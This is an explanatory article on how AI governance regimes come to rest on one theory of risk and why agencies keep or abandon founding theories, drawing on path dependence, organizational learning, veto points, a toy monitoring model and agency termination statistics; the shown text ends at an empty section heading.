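# Governance regimes built around a single theory of AI risk

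## What does it mean to build a regime around one theory of risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the effort by governments, international bodies and companies to limit the harm that AI does without giving up its benefits. The rules so far vary, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, mentions several. Utah requires chatbots in certain settings to identify themselves as artificial. Colorado passed a law that put a duty of care on firms that build and use automated decision systems. The European Union's AI Act covers, among other things, the large general-purpose models that underlie many products. The people who drafted these rules had different ideas of what goes wrong with AI.

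A theory of risk, or threat model, is an account of what causes a harm, who suffers it and where someone can stop it. A regime is the set of laws, agencies, treaties and standing procedures that govern one problem. Its founding theory is the theory of risk its makers based it on, which a reader can usually identify from its mandate, definitions and early records. Many people suspect that regimes keep their founding theories after the evidence has changed, though some cases count against this hypothesis.

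Every regime also needs a scope trigger, the legal test that decides whether a system, firm or use falls under the rules. Bommasani and colleagues give two examples: the computation behind a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), and the model's reach, which can be measured in users. A computation trigger covers the developer of a large model before anyone has used it, while a user trigger covers a popular product of any size. Justifying either trigger requires some view of where the danger comes from.

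Choices like these tend to persist. Path dependence means that early choices make later departures from them harder or less likely. Lock-in means that leaving the early path is no longer a practical option; *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks, treats it as the stricter form of path dependence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which draws on the political scientist Paul Pierson, attributes lock-in less to the merits of the winning option than to coordination, sunk costs, organisational routines and sometimes a small accident. (Pierson's own work centres on increasing returns, where each step along a path makes the next step in the same direction more beneficial.) *Expert Assessment* also describes regulators' narrow focus on AI's direct environmental impacts as "governance lock-in", but path dependence seems the better term there, since nothing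 obvious prevents a legislature from adding the indirect impacts next year.

### Four founding theories

One theory places the danger in the AI system itself, which may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. On this view the danger grows with scale, because larger training runs produce more capable systems, and a more capable system with the wrong goals is harder to stop. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, take the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as representative of this view. MIRI expects a misaligned superintelligence to disempower or kill everyone, and it wants states to coordinate to halt development or regulate it strictly. A regime built on this theory would regulate developers before or during training, which makes training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, an appealing scope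 trigger.

The misuse theory holds that AI causes harm when people use it maliciously. The system does what its user asks, and the user wants malware, a cloned voice for a fraud, or sexual images of children. Third parties suffer the harm. On this theory, the way to prevent it is to control access by restricting who may use the system, refusing some requests, and monitoring for suspicious use. The theory doesn't cover an AI that does damage without a malicious user. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy that reviewed the March 2025 draft of the California report, notes that the draft lists malicious misuse separately from malfunction. The draft classifies damage without a malicious user as malfunction, together with bias, so which theory covers a given risk depends a good deal on who is classifying it.

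Algorithmic discrimination occurs when software used to make decisions about individuals, such as in hiring or lending, treats some groups worse than others. Skewed data or careless design causes it, the rejected applicants bear the harm, and the firm that makes the decision can stop it. Colorado and New York City both legislated on this theory, and its typical tool is the bias audit, which compares how often the software favours different demographic groups. The scholarship behind the theory is much broader. Oldenburg and Papyshev give the example of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which has concerns that a bias audit mostly misses, including the distribution of power and the right of communities to refuse a harmful system altogether.

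In the debate on autonomous weapons, the harm comes from the absence of human judgement at the moment of attack. Once someone activates the weapon, it selects a target from its sensor data and fires. Civilians suffer most, though some critics hold that a machine's decision to kill also wrongs soldiers. The remedy is to have a human make that decision. It is hard to say whether this theory covers software that recommends a target to an officer, because a human still makes the decision, at least formally.

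Real laws don't fit neatly into these four outlines. Oldenburg and Papyshev connect the EU's AI Act with the scholarship on present harms, while Bommasani and colleagues cite the same Act as legislation on foundation models (another name for general-purpose models), which is closer to the scale theory. Oldenburg and Papyshev also read only one manifesto-style text for each of their three camps, which is weak evidence about legislation. Their more useful finding is that each camp narrows the remedies its members take seriously. MIRI's camp turns to centralised control. Accelerationists, who regard AI as a leap that governments should not delay, reject regulation, and some critical scholars come close to treating reform as futile.

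### Where the theory sits once a regime exists

Suppose a legislature passes a law based on the scale theory. The theory will then shape regulation even if people stop believing it, because it is built into the law's definitions and the agency's mandate and staffing. If the law defines a "covered model" as one trained with more than a certain amount of compute, it doesn't cover a small model that does great damage. An agency told to prevent loss of control has weak grounds for spending its budget on tenant screening. Its managers also hire to suit the mandate, so ten years later the senior staff are machine-learning engineers, who recognise engineering faults more readily than labour-market ones.

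Measurements may matter more than any of these. An agency that collects only compute figures and test scores will have years of data on both but none on complaints from rejected job applicants. It will lack evidence against its theory of risk because no one collected it, even if no one tried to suppress it.

The forum, meaning the body in which members negotiate and revise the rules, decides whose experience counts. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), an analysis of AI policy in Africa, reports that only one African country takes part in the international network of AI safety institutes, and warns that governance arrangements are hard to reverse once established. A government outside the forum cannot put its own theory of risk on the agenda. Finally, the constituency consists of the firms, auditors, campaigners and researchers whose income or standing depends on the current rules.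 Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that firms learn to design their systems around regulatory categories. A firm that has paid for that redesign has a reason to defend the categories, even against people who have a better account of the danger.

The six places change at different speeds. A legislature can rewrite a definition in one vote, but expertise changes over the course of careers. A legislature can therefore remove the founding theory from a statute while the staff, the data and the interested parties stay the same. With AI, the definitions may also be built into software. *Why do we need social singularity?* uses the phrase "foundational imprints" for early choices that leave lasting traces in later models. These include the alignment procedures and instruction hierarchies through which a company or country writes its policy into a model's behaviour.

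### How deep a revision goes

Regulators revise rules all the time, so the depth of a revision is more informative than the fact that it happened. The shallowest revisions change a number, such as a threshold. Deeper ones change a list, for example by adding a substance or a banned use. Still deeper revisions change the category of thing that the rules regulate, say from weapons to the software that feeds them. The deepest revisions change which harm the regime exists to prevent.

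Chemical regulation illustrates the differences. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the UCLA Law Review, recounts how Rachel Carson drew attention in the early 1960s to fat-soluble organic chemicals that build up in living things. Thirty years later, Theo Colborn and her colleagues found that some of the same chemicals disrupt hormones at much lower concentrations. A regulator whose rules rest on Carson's mechanism could respond to the later finding by lowering a limit, which changes a number, or by listing more chemicals. It could also change the category it regulates, from chemicals that accumulate to chemicals that interfere with hormones. Or legislators could rewrite the statute to protect human development instead of wildlife.

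Some revisions look shallower than they are. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to update threshold values and, if necessary, replace the metric. Raising a compute threshold changes a number, but replacing compute with a count of users changes the category the law regulates from big models to popular products, even though it sounds equally technical. The depth of a revision also doesn't reliably indicate its effect, since a legislature can leave a law's stated purpose intact while setting the threshold so high that the law applies to nobody.

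### When does a regime count as resistant to evidence?

If a regime's makers never revised its category, they may have had no reason to. We can call this resistance only if contrary evidence existed, the regime's own experts knew about it, the rules stayed the same at the level of revision the evidence called for, and the weakness of the evidence does not explain why.

That last condition is the hardest to judge. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that scientists are bound to treat a newly identified cause of harm as uncertain at first, and that their sincere disagreement gets mixed up with advocacy by people who stand to lose from regulation. This happened with smog from car exhaust and with acid rain, and slowness in such cases is weak evidence of anything. Climate change is a clearer case, because scientists had known the basic mechanism for a century and, according to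 the article, had confirmed its quantitative importance two to three decades before it reached the policy agenda.

The early internet, a case study used by Bommasani and colleagues, shows how the test works when the history is disputed. Its protocols were designed for a small community of people who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that compromised 5 to 10 per cent of connected computers within a day. Bommasani and colleagues write that researchers had identified the weaknesses decades earlier, and that policymakers responded to individual incidents without changing the underlying structure. The Internet Governance Project objects that no internet protocol existed two decades before 1988, and that a 1976 article cited in the report attributed weaknesses to operating systems.

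The objection looks right for the years before the 1988 worm, because the experts cannot have known what the test requires them to have known. After the worm, the evidence was public, and according to Bommasani and colleagues the security gaps persisted into the commercial era. Even then, the cost of rebuilding a network already in use might explain the inaction better than loyalty to an old assumption. A regime can meet all four conditions for respectable reasons, most obviously cost.

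### Why early entrenchment worries people

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people must foresee them and be able to change the technology. Early on, they can change it but know too little about the harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, constituencies have grown up around the technology and "control has become costly and slow", as *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* quotes him. He recommended favoring decisions that people can easily correct once they find a mistake.

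The problem Collingridge described with technologies can also affect rules. Legislators who act early write a theory of risk into law when they know least, and the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* observes that governments rarely repeal regulations.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that experience refutes the starkest form of the dilemma. A new technology often does harm in an old way, for example through a known pollutant, and regulators can deal with that even if they don't understand the invention itself. In nuclear power and civil aviation, the ways to disaster are hard to calculate, but a limited number of competent operators can build in many layers of precaution. Scientific research is controllable because public funders can pause it, as the United States did with experiments meant to make highly lethal influenza viruses spread among mammals.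 The article acknowledges that a few quiet decades prove little about rare catastrophes. Its analysis is less reassuring about AI, which it groups with synthetic biology and nanotechnology as weakly defined technologies. Each of these names covers many activities with different risks, so a rule can easily cover too much or too little.

Economists have a more exact version of the worry. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, developed the idea that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when the alternative is irreversible, its merits are uncertain and more information is expected. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on environmental cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that a decision-maker can either keep or clear for farmland. Waiting one period reveals how valuable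 the forest is. If it is very valuable, keeping it yields 320 in total. If not, keeping it yields 60, while clearing it after the wait yields 140.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes even odds and a value of 200 for clearing the forest at once. Keeping the forest for good is worth 190, the average of 320 and 60, so a straight comparison favors clearing. Waiting and then choosing is worth 230, the average of 320 and 140. The quasi-option value is the gain from waiting over the best immediate commitment, here 30. The OECD adds that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance, a condition that matters for AI.

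Irreversibility can be a reason to regulate early as well as a reason to wait. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, distinguishes two kinds. Money spent on complying with a policy can't be recovered, which favours waiting, but environmental damage may be permanent, which favours acting early. In his simplest model, where the policy's whole cost is sunk, the policy is worth adopting only once the harm from each unit of pollutant reaches the ordinary cost-benefit threshold multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty about future harm grows. The harm must be one and a half times the ordinary threshold when γ is 3, and double when γ is 2. AI law involves both kinds of irreversibility, since rules become hard to change and so do the uses of AI that spread without them. If anything, option value favours rules that legislators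 can easily revise.

Longtermists, who give great moral weight to people in the far future, apply the argument to the whole species. Some institutions or values could become so firmly fixed that no later generation could reconsider them, and the loss would last as long as humanity does. On this view, keeping humanity's choices open can be worth more than settling early on the option that looks best today. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* qualifies this claim. Reversibility is a matter of degree, delay can mean missing an opportunity, and waiting is better than acting only if the later decision will be better informed or the action itself will do more good by then.

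### Can anyone anticipate the dangers at all?

The Internet Governance Project thinks the whole exercise is misconceived, because nobody knows how a transformative technology will fit into society until it starts to do so. In its review, it argues that foresight extends three or four years at most. Regulators who set out in 1975 to secure the future internet would have faced a telephone monopoly and a world without personal computers, and would have been wrong about most of the problems. The Project would rather respond to problems as they arise and regulate particular applications, such as flight control. Paz argues that even better forecasts would not help much, because firms adapt to whatever categories regulators choose and the harm moves to places where the rules do not apply. His working paper reasons from systems theory and offers no case data.

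Both objections count more against a law that permanently fixes its list of dangers than against foresight itself. Many new technologies have done their damage through familiar mechanisms, and three or four years is long enough to schedule a review. A government that waits also still needs a theory. If it leaves models alone and regulates flight software, hiring tools and medical devices separately, it has decided that harm arises in applications, and it will soon have definitions, specialists and a constituency built around that decision.

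## Why would an agency keep its theory when the evidence changes?

Sociologists, economists and political scientists have proposed several reasons why an agency might keep acting on its founding theory of risk after the evidence has turned against it, even though its officials can read new studies and change their minds. These explanations are easy to confuse because in each one the agency's behavior stays the same. But they lead to different expectations about what happens along the way, and a remedy for one mechanism may do nothing about another.

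### The founders' toolkit

The oldest explanation comes from a 1965 essay by the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe. The reprint of *Social structure and organizations* (Stinchcombe, 2000) defines an organization as a set of stable social relations deliberately created to pursue specific goals over time. Founders have to build an organization from the ways of organising people that exist in their day. *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), from his selected papers, gives the example of urban construction. The industry's structure of craft workers, specialised subcontractors and craft unions developed before the industrial revolution in European cities, where settlement was dense, courts enforced contracts and wage labourers could move between employers. Construction has largely kept that structure, a persistence that later writers call imprinting.

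Imprinting would leave an AI agency founded in 2024 with the instruments of that year, such as model evaluations and compute reports, and with the view of danger that those instruments suit. Unlike the other explanations, it also implies that agencies should resemble others of the same age, even when their subjects differ. Stinchcombe thinks the craft structure in his example survived partly because it suits the problems of building, as well as through tradition and vested interest, so persistence isn't necessarily a sign of failure.

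### What the staff think their job is

James Q. Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) traces persistence to an agency's daily work. Drawing on studies of the military, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Forest Service and many other agencies, Wilson argues that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks, roughly the work on which its success most depends. An agency has a mission when its staff share and endorse one view of that work. Kettl's essay *Bureaucratic Breakdown* (The Regulatory Review, 2012) stresses the role of "operators", the front-line staff, who define the culture by what they do and the habits they pass on to newcomers. Managers have other incentives, and problems can go unaddressed at both levels. Kettl also takes from Wilson a warning that a narrow vision can undermine an agency's own mission.

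On this account, an agency should neglect some of its tasks more than others. Suppose a statute requires an AI regulator to test models before release and also to handle complaints from the public. If the staff are engineers who regard testing as the real job, they will probably do it well and treat the complaints as a minor chore. Rewriting the statute may then change little, because the staff didn't get their idea of the job from it. New recruits and new promotion criteria would do more. Imprinting gives no reason to expect this difference between tasks.

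### Increasing returns and the path to lock-in

In 1989, the economist Brian Arthur published a mathematical model of competing technologies that become more attractive as more people adopt them. An urn holding one red ball and one white ball illustrates the logic. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The first few draws affect the final mix far more than later ones. In a stronger version, the leading colour's chance of being drawn exceeds its share of the urn, and one colour eventually fills almost the whole urn, though nobody can predict which.

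The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the argument to politics in 2000. A firm with an inferior product eventually loses customers, but a public body has ambiguous goals and uncertain evidence about what its actions achieve. In *Organizational Path Dependence*, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) quote his description of politics as "a far, far murkier environment". They accept the description but argue that murkiness is a condition that makes a path easier to form, not a mechanism that keeps anyone on it.

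With increasing returns, the order of events matters. Two agencies with the same mandate, the same budget and, eventually, the same evidence could settle on opposite theories because one handled a fraud case in its first month and the other a malfunctioning model. A minor incident in the first year could also influence an agency's theory more than a major one in the fifteenth.

Sydow and colleagues apply this logic to single organizations and describe three phases. In the preformation phase the choice is open, although the organization's history makes some options more likely than others. A decision then sets off a self-reinforcing process. Sydow and colleagues note that these triggers can be large and deliberate, whereas Arthur pictured them as small accidents. They say the VHS videotape format beat Sony's technically superior Beta after Matsushita secured films through an agreement with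 the major Hollywood studios. During the formation phase the options narrow. In the lock-in phase the organization can no longer adopt a better alternative, though its members still have a "corridor" of small variations around a fixed core.

Four mechanisms drive the narrowing:

- Coordination effects: a shared rule saves everyone more trouble the more people follow it. Once laboratories, auditors and officials all use one reporting form, a person who prefers another form has to persuade all of them.
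- Complementarity: practices that fit together are worth more together than apart. A compute threshold goes with chip records and with staff who can read them, so replacing any one of these creates a misfit.
- Learning effects: people get faster and make fewer errors at what they repeat, which makes starting again elsewhere less attractive.
- Adaptive expectations: people adopt what they expect others to adopt, partly to avoid looking like outsiders.

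(The regulatory examples here are hypothetical; Sydow and colleagues write mostly about firms such as Polaroid and Intel.)

Beliefs can reinforce themselves in a similar way. Sydow and colleagues cite Douglas McGregor's "Theory X", in which managers assume that employees are lazy and control them tightly. The employees respond with apathy, which the managers take as proof. A regulator who assumes that firms will cheat could produce the same spiral. A later article by Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (2020), adds the example of Yahoo!, whose managers avoided any joint venture that would limit the company's ability to evolve. They credited this rule when things went well and blamed some limit on the company's evolution when things went badly.

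Path dependence differs from several similar processes because its three phases include a long period in which the pattern works well. In imprinting, the pattern already exists when the organization is founded. In escalating commitment, a course of action fails from the start and people persist with it to justify themselves. A path-dependent organization benefits from its pattern until circumstances change, and by then it can no longer abandon the pattern. An agency in this position will be able to point to a real record of success.

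Sydow and colleagues set a demanding standard for proving path dependence. A researcher has to show that the organization persists despite a superior alternative, identify the feedback that produced the rigidity, and trace it back to a triggering event. In a 2020 article, they call path dependence "more the exception than the rule" and report that historical case analysis is the most common method in studies that use the theory. Researchers tend to pick a case because something persisted, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often agencies get stuck. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis went further and argued that harmful lock-in should be rare, because anyone who stands to gain from a switch has a reason to pay for it. This objection seems weaker for public agencies than for markets, since no investor can buy a regulator and reorganise it.

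### Getting better at the inferior method

Levitt and March's *Organizational Learning* (1988) describes a "competency trap", which can occur even if nobody in an organization is stubborn or self-interested. The organization gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it uses that procedure more and improves at it. Meanwhile, it gains too little experience with a superior procedure to make that one worth using.

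Their review also gives the usual formula for learning by doing, which researchers first found in aircraft production. It says that the cost of the nth unit is the cost of the first multiplied by n to the power −a. A made-up case shows how this can lead to the trap. If a is 0.32, each doubling of experience cuts the cost by a fifth. An agency's old method of inspection cost 100 per case at first and costs about 26 after 64 cases. A new method starts at 60 and improves at the same rate, so it is cheaper than the old one at any given level of experience. But the agency would have to use it about fourteen times before it beat the old method's current cost. Managers who compare the two on a single trial will find the old method cheaper and keep it every time.

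By the same arithmetic, the trap would have failed if the new method had started at 20, because the first trial would have shown that it was better. Levitt and March likewise say the status quo is unlikely to last when the alternative is far better. A competency trap should therefore keep an agency from switching to a slightly better theory of risk but not to a far better one, whereas vested interests might resist the far better one hardest. Funding practice with the new option can also break the trap, and Sydow and colleagues, following Arthur, suggest a subsidy that lets the new option catch up. For coordination effects, they recommend assuring each party that the others will switch too, which costs much less.

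Levitt and March are less hopeful about the frames through which people interpret experience. Organizations hold on to their stories and beliefs "in the face of considerable potential disconfirmation". Supporters of a policy tend to read its failure as a sign that officials did not pursue it vigorously enough, so a disaster that should weaken a theory can strengthen it. But organizations also contain people who opposed the policy all along, and new leaders tend to judge their predecessors' results harshly. Levitt and March conclude that organizations often judge outcomes more negatively than individuals do.

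### Who gains and who can say no

Resistance may come from outside the agency. In *The Limits of Organizational Change*, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman observes that almost any significant proposal hurts someone, at least in that person's view. Some opponents want to protect advantages they get from present arrangements. Others fear that a service they value will get worse, or resent the burden of changing. According to research on policy feedback, a policy can also create people with a stake in keeping it. For example, a law that requires annual audits creates work for auditors.

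If an agency keeps its theory because of its constituencies, resistance to change should come from those with money at stake, and it should continue after the agency's own staff have changed their minds. Firms that have already paid to comply should be among the theory's defenders, especially if their smaller competitors have not. A better study of the hazard won't change their position much, but compensation might.

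A veto point is a stage in a decision at which someone can stop a change. Ellen Immergut used the idea in the early 1990s to explain why European countries with similar doctors' lobbies ended up with different health systems. George Tsebelis generalised it in *Veto Players* (2002), arguing that policy becomes more stable as more actors must agree and as their preferences move apart. If a reform has an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each stage, it has a 33 per cent chance of passing five stages and an 11 per cent chance of passing ten.

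The statute can stay as it was even if every expert in the agency and most legislators have abandoned the old theory. The rule may then change abruptly when an election removes one opponent of the change, which is hard to explain by habits or skills. Guidance that an agency can amend alone should also change faster than a treaty that needs consensus. By the standard of Sydow and colleagues, a fixed set of veto points would not count as path dependence, because it makes change difficult but not steadily more difficult.

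### A small model of monitoring

None of these accounts covers in much detail where the contrary evidence would come from, and an agency mostly finds the evidence it looks for. The following model, which is original to this reference and not based on data, illustrates this problem.

An agency watches for two hazards, A and B. Let r be the ratio of its monitoring effort on A to its effort on B. It detects each hazard in proportion to the effort it spends, so the ratio of A to B in its records is r multiplied by the ratio of their true rates. It then sets next year's effort by those records:

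next year's r = (r × rate of A / rate of B)^γ

The exponent γ (gamma) measures how strongly the agency's effort responds to its records. When γ is 1, the agency divides its effort in proportion to the number of entries it has recorded for each hazard. When γ is above 1, the hazard with more entries gets more than its proportional share, perhaps because budget committees reward busy units.

Now suppose B is three times as frequent as A, but the agency has put most of its effort into A because of its founding theory. An r of 9 means that 90 per cent of the effort goes to A, and an r of 19 means that 95 per cent does.

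| γ | r at the start | After one year | After two years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 9 | 1.7 | 0.76 | settles at 1/3 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 1 | keeps falling |
| 2 | 4 | 1.8 | 0.35 | keeps falling |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 | stays at 9 |
| 2 | 19 | 40 | 179 | keeps rising |

With γ at 1, the agency corrects itself even though its records understate B at first, but it overshoots. After the third year r is 1/3, which matches the true rates, but it keeps falling until the agency hardly watches A. The agency overshoots because it treats its records as a measure of the world and ignores that they also reflect its own effort. Effort settles in line with the true rates only if the response is weaker, such as with γ at 1/2.

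With γ at 2, the starting value of r determines whether the agency discovers B. The tipping point is the value at which r stays constant from year to year, where r = (r/3)², which is 9. The agency discovers B if it starts below 9. If it starts above 9, each year's records make A look more dominant than the year before, and officials who faithfully follow their own data move further from the truth. A large enough difference between the hazards would still correct the error. If B were five times as frequent as A, the tipping point would be 25, and the agency that started at 19 would discover B. Levitt and March make a similar point about greatly superior alternatives.

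The problem is worse if the law excludes B. The agency then puts no effort into B, r has no finite value, and the agency never records a case of B, however common B becomes. Changing γ makes no difference. The agency can learn about B only from someone outside, such as a hospital, a journalist or a court.

The model leaves out a great deal, most importantly rare catastrophes, because it counts events without regard to their severity. Suppose A is a disaster with a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, and B is a minor harm that happens weekly. The agency has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no disaster in twenty years, and if it followed its records it would then move everything to B. That would count as self-correction in the model, but it might be the worst mistake the agency could make. For hazards of this kind, keeping a founding theory despite the incident data can be the right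 policy.

Quiet years can also make an agency overconfident. Levitt and March use the term "superstitious learning" for cases where people feel sure they have learned something but have misjudged what caused the outcome. An organization that succeeds whatever it does will credit its current routines. A regulator of rare disasters will see none in most years, whatever it does, so its staff can grow confident in procedures that have prevented nothing.

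The model also assumes that monitoring doesn't affect the hazards, but A may be rare because the agency watches it. The model leaves out critics as well. *Why do we need social singularity?* faults two scenarios of gradual human disempowerment by AI for including only feedback that makes the danger worse and no opposition that might check it. The same criticism applies to the runs above the tipping point, because in practice a newspaper or a rival agency might step in long before r reached 179.

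### Change without a new statute

Another objection is that these theories don't account for gradual change. In *Beyond Continuity*, Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen (2005) argued that institutions often change a great deal through small steps, without a crisis or formal replacement. The kinds of gradual change they describe include layering, drift and conversion.

In layering, legislators add new rules without repealing the old ones. They might add a duty to report incidents to a law about large training runs, and in time the reports might matter more than the original compute threshold. In drift, a rule's text stays the same, but its effect changes because circumstances change. A fixed compute threshold drifts if developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute. In conversion, officials use an existing rule for a new purpose, such as applying a law on deceptive advertising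 to a chatbot that poses as a doctor.

In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen try to predict which of these will occur, based on whether defenders of the status quo have strong veto possibilities and whether officials have much discretion in interpreting and enforcing the rule. Where vetoes are strong, they expect layering if officials have little discretion and drift if they have a lot. Where vetoes are weak, they expect replacement if officials have little discretion and conversion if they have a lot. If they are right, veto points mostly redirect change, and a researcher who looks only for amended statutes will overstate how often regimes keep their founding theories.

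Layering and conversion seem to count against the hypothesis that regimes keep their theories. Drift is harder to classify. Streeck and Thelen treat it as change because the rule's effects change, but a drifting regime keeps its theory even though it no longer controls the problem.

Thelen has also criticised models like the typewriter-keyboard one for treating the first choice as too accidental and everything after it as too fixed. Sydow and colleagues reply that people act in every phase, and that a path would fade if they stopped reproducing it. They allow for variation inside the corridor but treat whether it can ever add up to leaving the path as a separate question, and the disagreement is largely about that question. A compute law with ten added duties might be a new regime or the old one with extra administrative work, and one can find out by looking at what the staff spend their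 time on.

### When slowness is reasonable

An agency that changed its theory after every alarming report would also do badly, and some inertia protects it from three problems that Levitt and March describe. An organization that learns quickly when choosing among alternative routines tends to run a greater risk of settling on an inferior one, because it commits before practice has shown what each can do. People making inferences pay too little attention to sample size and overrate recent or striking events. Ambiguity also helps theorists promote their favourite frameworks.

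In statistics, the standard rule for combining an existing estimate with a noisy new measurement is to give the measurement a weight equal to the estimate's variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If this year's incident count has three times the variance of the agency's existing estimate, the agency should move its estimate a quarter of the way towards the count.

The monitoring model can include this caution by having the agency move r only a quarter of the way each year, measured on a logarithmic scale. With γ at 1, the agency still gets from 9 to 1, but in eight years instead of two. With γ at 2, the tipping point is still 9, and an agency that starts above it drifts away from the truth more slowly. Slowness and self-reinforcement are therefore separate faults, and only self-reinforcement keeps the agency wrong permanently. In practice they can be difficult to tell apart, because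 three or four years of noisy figures may fit either.

An agency with good reasons to change its theory slowly should still record the hazard it doubts and be able to say how much more evidence would change its mind. An agency that puts no effort into hazard B can do neither. It also can't justify its slowness by pointing to noisy data, because it has no data on B.

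## Do public agencies in fact keep their founding missions?

The theories of persistence explain why an agency might keep its theory of risk, but not how often agencies do. Most available statistics don't show this either, because they count organizations, and an organization can disappear while its mission carries on. In 1995, for example, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and trucking, and created the Surface Transportation Board to perform its remaining functions. An organization can also keep its name and staff while it takes up different work.

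### How many agencies survive

The belief that agencies last more or less forever owes a lot to the political scientist Herbert Kaufman. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), he found that 148 of the 175 US federal bodies in his 1923 sample, or 85 per cent, still existed in 1973.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) reported almost the opposite. Lewis studied 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and wrote that 62 per cent had ended by the close of that period. The percentage seems to be a slip, because he counted 251 terminations, which is 59 per cent of 426. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of his article, gave 59 per cent, but *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017), a review of twelve studies, repeats the 62.

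Much of the gap between Kaufman and Lewis comes from their choice of agencies. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in two different years, so an agency that opened in 1933 and closed in 1943 appears in neither group. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) show how much this could matter in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, which traces 63 federal organizations that the Roosevelt administration set up between 1933 and 1936. More than half lasted no longer than twelve years, and only 16 still existed in 2007. Kaufman admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". Lewis adds that Kaufman looked only at executive departments, where agencies may be more durable than elsewhere.

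The agencies that existed in 1923 had also survived their early years, when the risk of termination seems to be highest. *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) reanalysed Lewis's data and found that this risk starts low, peaks about five years after an agency's creation and then mostly declines. A smaller peak appears at 28 years, but few agencies in the data lasted that long.

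Researchers also disagree about when an agency has ended. The United States Government Manual's *History of Agency Organizational Changes* (2020), a later edition of the official list Lewis used, lists terminated, transferred and renamed agencies in a single index, so each researcher has to sort them. Lewis didn't count a change of name alone as a termination, but he did count a change in name, location and functions, even if the staff and some functions continued. Carpenter and Lewis also required changes in personnel and organization, and they excluded temporary agencies. They still found that 227 of 398 agencies, or 57 per cent, had ended.

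According to a review by Kuipers and colleagues, some researchers count a name change alone as a termination, while others count only full abolition. The UK's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in 2025, would count as terminated only under the first definition. Across the twelve studies in the review, the share of organizations terminated ranges from 37 to 75 per cent.

These shares also depend on how long researchers followed the agencies. A fairer comparison divides the number of deaths by the number of agency-years, with one agency-year being one agency existing for one year. The table below uses the studies' own counts, except for Kaufman's agency-years, which are estimated by assuming that the 27 deaths were spread evenly over the fifty years. *Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016), also included in the table, followed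 142 independent federal agencies from 1933 to 2011 and found that 74 had ended.

| Study | Bodies | Share ended | Agency-years | Deaths per 100 agency-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 | 15% | about 8,100 | 0.3 |
| Lewis | 426 | 59% | 6,550 | 3.8 |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 398 | 57% | 6,299 | 3.6 |
| Boin and colleagues (2010) | 63 | 75% | 1,854 | 2.5 |
| Boin and colleagues (2016) | 142 | 52% | 4,885 | 1.5 |

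The New Deal sample has the largest share of bodies that died but not the highest death rate, because Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen followed them for seven decades. Kaufman's rate is less than a tenth of Lewis's. Carpenter and Lewis use a stricter definition of death than Lewis but find nearly the same rate, so the choice of sample probably matters more than the definition, although these two studies share most of their data. Glor (2013) compared mortality studies across sectors and was surprised to find that the US federal government had the highest average death rate, above private firms. That ranking is unreliable because researchers define the death of an agency and the death of a firm so differently.

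### Why agencies die

Lewis found that an agency's yearly risk of termination rose by about 67 per cent when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. Agencies based in statute ran about half the risk of those based on executive action. An agency's opponents try to destroy it once they have the power, and they may do so whether or not its view of the hazard is correct. The high death rate is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis that regimes keep their theories of risk. It would be stronger evidence if agencies died because the facts had turned against those theories.

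Carpenter and Lewis give evidence a larger role. In their model, a politician creates an agency without knowing how often it will fail or defy her, and finds out through rare, costly events. She abolishes the agency once its total losses exceed those of an average agency of the same age by more than a certain threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of termination because termination is practically irreversible, which gives waiting a quasi-option value. A new agency has no record, so its risk of being abolished starts at zero. The risk rises as agencies build up records, then falls once most of the surviving agencies are ones that seldom fail.

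The model explains the peak at about five years fairly well, and it correctly predicts that agencies are less likely to be abolished under divided government, when abolition takes more bargaining. But the politician in the model learns only about failure and disloyalty. An agency can loyally and competently carry out a mistaken theory of risk for years, especially if the hazard it neglects is rare. Carpenter and Lewis also didn't test whether terminations soon follow visible failures, which would be the most direct evidence of learning.

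### When the mission outlives the agency, or the reverse

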